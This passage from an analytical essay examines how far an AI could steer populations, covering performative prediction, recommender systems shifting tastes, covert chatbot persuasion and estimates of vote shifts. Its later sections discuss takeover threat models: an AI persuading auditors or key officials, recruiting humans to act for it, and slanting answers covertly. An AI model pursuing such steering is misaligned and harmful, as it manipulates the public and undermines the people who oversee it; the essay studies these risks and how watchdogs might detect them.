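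The forum's members took part without pay, so AI's advantage isn't limited to paid surveys. But unlike most people, they had come to hear counterarguments. Linch, who writes for the research group Forethought, gives more weight to the scarcity of visible effects in the world than to the experiments. Linch's best guess is that current AI is between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include winning attention and building relationships.

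Getting attention is therefore much harder for a campaign than for a company with a popular chatbot. A campaign has to find people who will reply, while the company already has its users' attention, although they seldom talk about the subject it wants to influence. The company could also do more than Velez and colleagues tried, such as training the model to persuade instead of just adding an instruction, or slanting its answers on many subjects.

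Neither the stealth experiment nor the laboratory studies measured how a slanted answer affects someone who asks their usual chatbot how to vote. That person is paying attention, trusts the chatbot enough to ask, and may be about to fill in a ballot. But Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's text, so outsiders could look for it by regularly asking the same questions and comparing the answers.

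## What the cases have in common and how far an AI could steer

Hardly any of the levers in the earlier cases required much knowledge of the people they moved. The cases differ far more in whether anyone could forecast the effect and in how long it lasted:

| Case | What was stable | Lever | Effect | Forecast or trial? | Did it last? | Needed about individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French crime, 1825–1830 | About 7,000 accused a year | None known | – | Level forecast within 3% | – | Nothing |
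| French juries, 1831 | Conviction rate near 61% | Eight votes to convict instead of seven | −7 points | Calculable from old vote counts | Until the next reform | Nothing |
| Life insurance | Death rates at each age | Price, which changes who buys but not who dies | Hard to separate from longer lives | Deaths forecast, buyers' reactions not | Tables went out of date | Age, health, smoking |
| Suicide in England and Wales, 1963–1975 | National rate | Safer household gas | −35% | Neither; the fall was unexpected | Yes | Nothing |
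| Bing, 2012 | Not needed | New layout for ad headlines | +12% revenue | Trial | Unknown | Nothing |
| Facebook's election box | Not needed | Message with friends' photos | +0.2 to 0.4 points of turnout | Trial, then a similar result two years later | Had to work for one day | Names of friends |
| Government letters | Not needed | Clearer letter or reminder | +1.4 points | Practitioners guessed the average fairly well | Mostly one-off acts | An address |
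| American pensions | Slow sign-up by new staff | Automatic enrollment | +0.6% of income saved | Early projection was 2.6% | About a quarter of it | Nothing |
| Chatbots in Britain | Not needed | One persuasive conversation | +13 points out of 100 | Trial | 2 points left after 5 to 10 months | Nothing beforehand |

Quetelet and the early insurers needed a steady rate because they could compare the present only with past figures. Companies and nudge units did not need one because they had control groups. A steady rate therefore matters more for forecasting a total than for trying to change it.

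Forecasts of a change's effect were accurate when old records counted the cases it would affect. Poisson had a count of seven-vote verdicts, and the share of suicides that involved gas gave a nearly correct forecast for England and Wales, though not for Scotland. Forecasts made without such records were much rougher. The best language model tested so far predicts the results of economics experiments about as well as a trial with 280 people does.

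Changes to people's surroundings, such as safer gas, kept working as long as they stayed in place, while most of the effect of a conversation wore off within months. Automatic enrollment falls in between, because the default stays in place but many of the people it enrolled would have joined later anyway.

### Can a public forecast come true?

Anyone who steers a population has to account for people noticing and reacting. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction* that the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought such reactions ruined even forecasting. He argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong.

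Two papers from 1954 answered him by examining whether some forecast would still be right after everyone had read it and reacted. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) studied prices. The social scientist Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters to the leader (a bandwagon effect) or to the trailing candidate (an underdog effect).

Let f be the published forecast of a candidate's vote share, from 0 to 100, and R(f) the share the candidate gets once voters have seen it. The forecast is right if R(f) = f, which mathematicians call a fixed point of R. If the pollster publishes 0, the result cannot be lower, so R(f) − f is zero or more. If the pollster publishes 100, the result cannot be higher, so the difference is zero or less. Suppose that R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. Then the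 difference cannot change sign without passing through zero, so at least one forecast is right.

Without continuity there may be no such point. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, give an example in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one-half and 0 otherwise. A health ministry would create something similar if it prevented an epidemic whenever the forecast risk reached 50% and did nothing below that. A forecaster who always publishes the last outcome as the next forecast will alternate between 1 and 0 for ever. A constant forecast of one-half has the smallest possible error, which is one-half every time.

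Such jumps are less likely in large populations. Each voter may switch sides suddenly, but if different voters switch at different forecasts, the total changes gradually. Jumps occur again when one authority acts for everyone, as the ministry does.

In a whole economy, even good behavior of this kind may not be enough. In *On the predictability of economic events*, which continues Grunberg and Modigliani's work, Jordan (1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist in an otherwise well-behaved economy unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

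### Finding the forecast that comes true

Even if a correct forecast exists, the pollster has to find it. Suppose the candidate's share, in percent, is 40 plus 0.3 times the forecast. The pollster publishes 50, sees in a follow-up survey that support has moved to 55, publishes 55, and so on. Each correction closes 70% of the remaining gap to the correct forecast, which is 40/0.7, or about 57.1.

Repeated correction fails if people react too strongly. Suppose that voters flock to the underdog, so that the share is 120 minus 1.2 times the forecast (but never below 0 or above 100). A correct forecast still exists, at 54.5, but each correction overshoots it by more than the last:

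| Round | Forecast if the result is 40 + 0.3f | Forecast if the result is 120 − 1.2f | The same, correcting only halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 55 | 60 | 55 |
| 3 | 56.5 | 48 | 54.5 |
| 4 | 56.95 | 62.4 | 54.55 |
| 5 | 57.09 | 45.1 | 54.55 |

After about a dozen rounds, the forecasts in the third column swing between 0 and 100. When the response is a straight line and the pollster moves the forecast all the way to each new result, the forecasts settle only if the line's slope is between −1 and 1. If the pollster moves only halfway to each new result, they settle almost at once.

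*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that when companies retrain a prediction model on new data, the model can settle even if it strongly influences what it predicts, given a suitable penalty on its size. Two consecutive updates can also be enough to measure that influence. In the underdog example, raising the forecast from 50 to 60 lowered the result from 60 to 48, a slope of −1.2. From this, the pollster can directly calculate the forecast that would match the result, 54.5.

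A pollster who cared about the result and not about accuracy could use the same curve to steer the result. In the bandwagon example, forecasts between 0 and 100 produce results between 40 and 70. To get 65, the pollster would have to publish 83 and be wrong by 18 points. Voters would soon stop believing such polls, and the curve's slope of 0.3 would shrink.

Steering is easier when more than one forecast would come true if made. A forecast that customers will empty a bank may start a run, while a forecast that they will leave their money alone may prevent one. The essay *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* models an AI forecaster whose predictions influence events. If such an AI were scored only for accuracy, it could choose between the two outcomes and be right either way.

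### The Lucas critique

Governments face a similar problem even if they publish no forecast. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the patterns in past economic data depend on how people made decisions under the policy in force at the time. If the policy changes, people have reason to decide differently, and the patterns change too.

The usual example is inflation and unemployment. In past data, high inflation often went with low unemployment, so a government might hope to create jobs by letting inflation rise. But once workers and firms expect the higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear. Lucas accepted that the economic models of his time were good at short-term forecasting, but denied that this made them good at predicting the effects of a new policy. In the terms used for the warning letter, officials had good evidence that a rate was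 predictable and mistook it for evidence about the effect of a change. Econometricians still dispute how many failed forecasts Lucas's argument explains.

In the earlier cases, people's reactions offset almost none of the effect of the French jury reform of 1831, about a twelfth of the effect of safer gas in England and Wales, 30% of compulsory pension saving, and perhaps three-quarters of the effect of safer gas in Scotland.

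None of these figures was obvious beforehand, but people reacted most cleverly where they had something to gain. Speculators searched the countryside for healthy old men because the government had mispriced its annuities, whereas hardly anyone had a reason to resist safer gas. If an AI steered people towards things they did not mind, their reactions would presumably undo less of its effect than if it worked against their interests.

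### Models that change the people they predict

Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning, where most theory had assumed that data stay the same whatever a model predicts. Their example is a bank that expects a customer to default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely. They call this performative prediction. Companies usually respond to such changes in the data by repeatedly retraining their models.

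Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to the model, specifically if ε < γ/β. Here ε is how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit, γ is a lower limit on how sharply the model's error curves upward around its best setting, and β is an upper limit on how quickly the slope of that error changes with the data or the model. For a single number judged by squared error, γ/β is 1, so the pollster's condition is a special case.

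Retraining does not always settle on the model with the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and the same mathematics applies to a lender. Suppose half the lender's customers have a 70% chance of repaying and half have a 30% chance. The lender uses its forecasts to set interest rates. This pushes each group's chance of repaying further from 50%, by a fifth of the distance between the forecast and 50%.

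Retraining settles at forecasts of 75% and 25%, which match the true chances. If the lender instead forecast 83% and 17%, the true chances would be 77% and 23%, and the average squared error would fall from 0.188 to 0.183. The exaggerated forecasts are wrong about the chances but score better because they make the customers more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which improves predictions for the population as it is, from steering, which changes the population to make it easier to predict.

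*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a recommender system, the software that chooses which posts or videos people see, can predict its users better if it makes them more predictable. Training the system to keep people engaged for a long time can be enough to cause this, even if no engineer intends it.

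In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell (2022), simulated users whose tastes changed with what they watched. A recommender trained for long-term engagement made those tastes converge, and one trained for short-term engagement did so to a lesser degree. With random recommendations, tastes stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction. When the researchers penalised a recommender for moving tastes away from paths they considered safe, it manipulated users less and still kept them engaged. They stress that nobody had yet measured how much of this happens on real platforms.

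*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) offers some evidence from real users, through a field experiment on a temporary campaign that a platform ran for the public good. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended, apparently because the recommender had learned from people's behavior during it and changed what it showed them. A short campaign can therefore have effects that outlast it, even if nobody planned them. But the experiment measured engagement, so it does not show that people's views or values changed.

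### Reach times effect

A rough estimate of how far a lever moves a population is

population shift = reach × average effect on the people reached.

Velez and colleagues report that one overt conversation moved a hypothetical vote on basic income by 21 points, while eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved it by 1 point. If 1% of a population accepts the overt conversation, the total vote moves by 0.21 points. If half of the population uses a chatbot with the stealth instruction, the total moves more, by 0.5 points, because the weaker method reaches 50 times as many people.

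Both shares are assumptions with some evidence behind them. For the first, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) placed an advertisement on Meta's platform offering people $1 to talk to a political chatbot, as reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Of the 8,253 people it reached, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. For the second, McQue reports a survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, but they don't all use the same one. A company with a fifth of the population as users would get a shift of 0.2 points.

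The stealth effect is already an average over everyone who got the altered chatbot, including the 40% who never saw basic income mentioned, so it doesn't need to be reduced again to account for them. But the estimate is very uncertain. If the altered chatbot reached half the population, the 95% range for the average effect across the whole population would be −0.8 to about 1.9 points.

Effects can also fade. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot initially raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 points, and that about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. If the same proportion of every effect survived, 0.21 points would shrink to 0.08. But a stealth campaign could keep going, so its effect need not shrink until the campaign stopped.

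Rivals reduce the total further. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns are already experimenting with AI texting, sometimes to persuade. If an opponent pushes the other way with half the force, half of the effect remains:

| | Overt conversation | Stealth persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the people reached | 21 points | 1 point |
| Assumed reach | 1% | 50% |
| Population shift | 0.21 points | 0.50 points |
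| Five weeks after it stops, if 5/13 is left | 0.08 points | 0.19 points |
| With a rival half as strong | 0.04 points | 0.10 points |

Chen and colleagues reached a similar figure using a different method. They calculated that showing their paid advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, equal to 0.04% of the adults shown the ad. At the price of their small test, this would cost roughly $4 million. A national campaign could easily afford that, so the number of people willing to talk is what limits the number of votes.

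The estimates may still be too high for a campaign that wants to push everyone in one direction, because Velez and colleagues had the chatbot argue against each person's own view. The overt conversation moved supporters of basic income away from it by 0.42 standard deviations, but moved opponents towards it by only 0.22.

### Why a capable AI might go much further

These figures come from current chatbots that argue about one policy. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) thinks that AI influence could well exceed that of the best humans in the near future, and that such influence is a key capability in many of the most likely early routes to an AI takeover. In a 2023 post that Tadepalli quotes, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence.

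Linch's broad definition of influence also covers shaping preferences, inventing ideologies and changing what people believe everyone else knows. An AI that is only slightly better than a champion debater would still gain a lot of influence if it were also good at these things.

An AI that controlled defaults and rankings would have the reach that a persuader has to struggle for. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term performative power for how much a platform can steer its participants through its predictions. On X, switching on the ranked feed moved answers to one question about Donald Trump by about 5 points. If we also assume that a quarter of all voters were newly exposed to a ranking with that effect, the total would move by about 1.2 points, more than with either chatbot in the table. This effect comes from a single experiment, however.

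An AI running a platform could also test changes continuously, as Bing does, keep the ones that work, and combine many small ones. Twenty changes worth 0.1 points each would add up to 2 points if their effects were independent and lasted. Nobody has tested such a combination on political opinions. At OpenAI, however, several updates that had each looked harmless together produced a model that flattered people far too much.

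Even the smallest effect in the table could decide a close contest. In Florida in 2000, 0.04% of the roughly six million voters was about 2,400 people, and the winning margin was 537 votes. Velez and colleagues, who are sceptical about covert persuasion, agree that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close election. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests could come to depend on who has the most powerful AI rather than who has the stronger case. An AI that acted in every contest would not need to know in advance which ones would be close.

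### Why it might not

Tadepalli and Simon doubt that AI can get enough people to listen. Chen and colleagues add that traditional advertising is still much easier to scale, though they expect this to change as more people use chatbots.

Velez and colleagues think a company would reveal what it was doing if its chatbot brought up politics more often or argued more forcefully. The chatbot's replies might also become less pleasant. They took the opening messages of 437 stealth conversations and generated new replies with the overt instruction. A model trained to predict people's preferences rated the stealth replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the overt ones. Users who dislike a chatbot can switch to another, so competition between companies limits persuasion, as competition between campaigns does.

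People's views are also harder to change on questions they care about. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues and in prominent elections than on basic income. The experiments on Facebook and X support this expectation, since hostility between the parties and party loyalty hardly changed in them.

Testing works only if someone can measure the goal. Carroll and colleagues point out that standard measures of engagement don't account for changes in users' preferences. Votes are even harder to measure, because American voting records show who voted but not for whom. An AI would have to rely on surveys to find out which of its changes had won votes. To detect an effect of 0.1 percentage points on a vote share near 50%, it would need answers from about 4 million people in each group. It could measure clicks on that scale, but the changes that increase clicks may not win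 votes.

Small effects are just as hard for outsiders to detect. Two polls would each need about 160,000 respondents to detect a shift of 0.5 points between them, and even then nobody could tell what caused it. Watchdogs therefore have to examine the means of influence, such as rankings and chatbot answers, rather than overall outcomes. Rankings are harder to examine than chatbots because watchdogs need data from many users or from the company.

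The sceptics have the better evidence about today's chatbots. Their strongest argument is that people seldom give a chatbot the chance to persuade them, but this does not apply to rankings and defaults, which influence people who came for another purpose. An AI that controlled rankings and defaults would face more serious obstacles in the risk of detection, people's firm opinions and goals that cannot be measured. A much more capable AI might forecast effects well enough to need fewer tests, but current models' forecasting errors are larger than the effects it would be looking for.

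### Some people or particular people

A small shift in a total is enough for some goals but not for others. Gaining half a percentage point would give a proposal a majority if 49.8% of voters already supported it, but not if 40% did. Small increases in sales raise companies' profits, and small increases in vaccination save lives, because each additional person adds to the benefit. To make a society give up a firmly held belief, an AI would need a far larger effect than any of these experiments found.

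Other goals depend on particular people, such as a minister who must sign an order or an engineer who holds a password. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the people who audit AI systems, whom an AI with the wrong goals might try to persuade. Knowing how people behave on average is little help here. If five officials must all agree, and an AI has an independent 30% chance of persuading each, it will succeed about once in 400 attempts. To do better, it would have to understand those five people, and models given long records of a person's answers are still poor at predicting that person's views. But the AI could learn about the officials by talking to them, so its chances might be better than predictions from records suggest.

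Some goals fall between these because they require some people's help, but not any particular person's. Tadepalli describes the worry that an AI unable to act in the world on its own could convince humans to act on its behalf. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would agree to help. If a million people read the AI's message, about 100 will agree, give or take 20. The AI does not need to predict who they are, because they will reply. The unpredictability of individuals, which Heninger and Johnson thought might make people harder to manipulate, gives no protection against this. The better protection is that any of the roughly 999,900 other people who read the message can report it.
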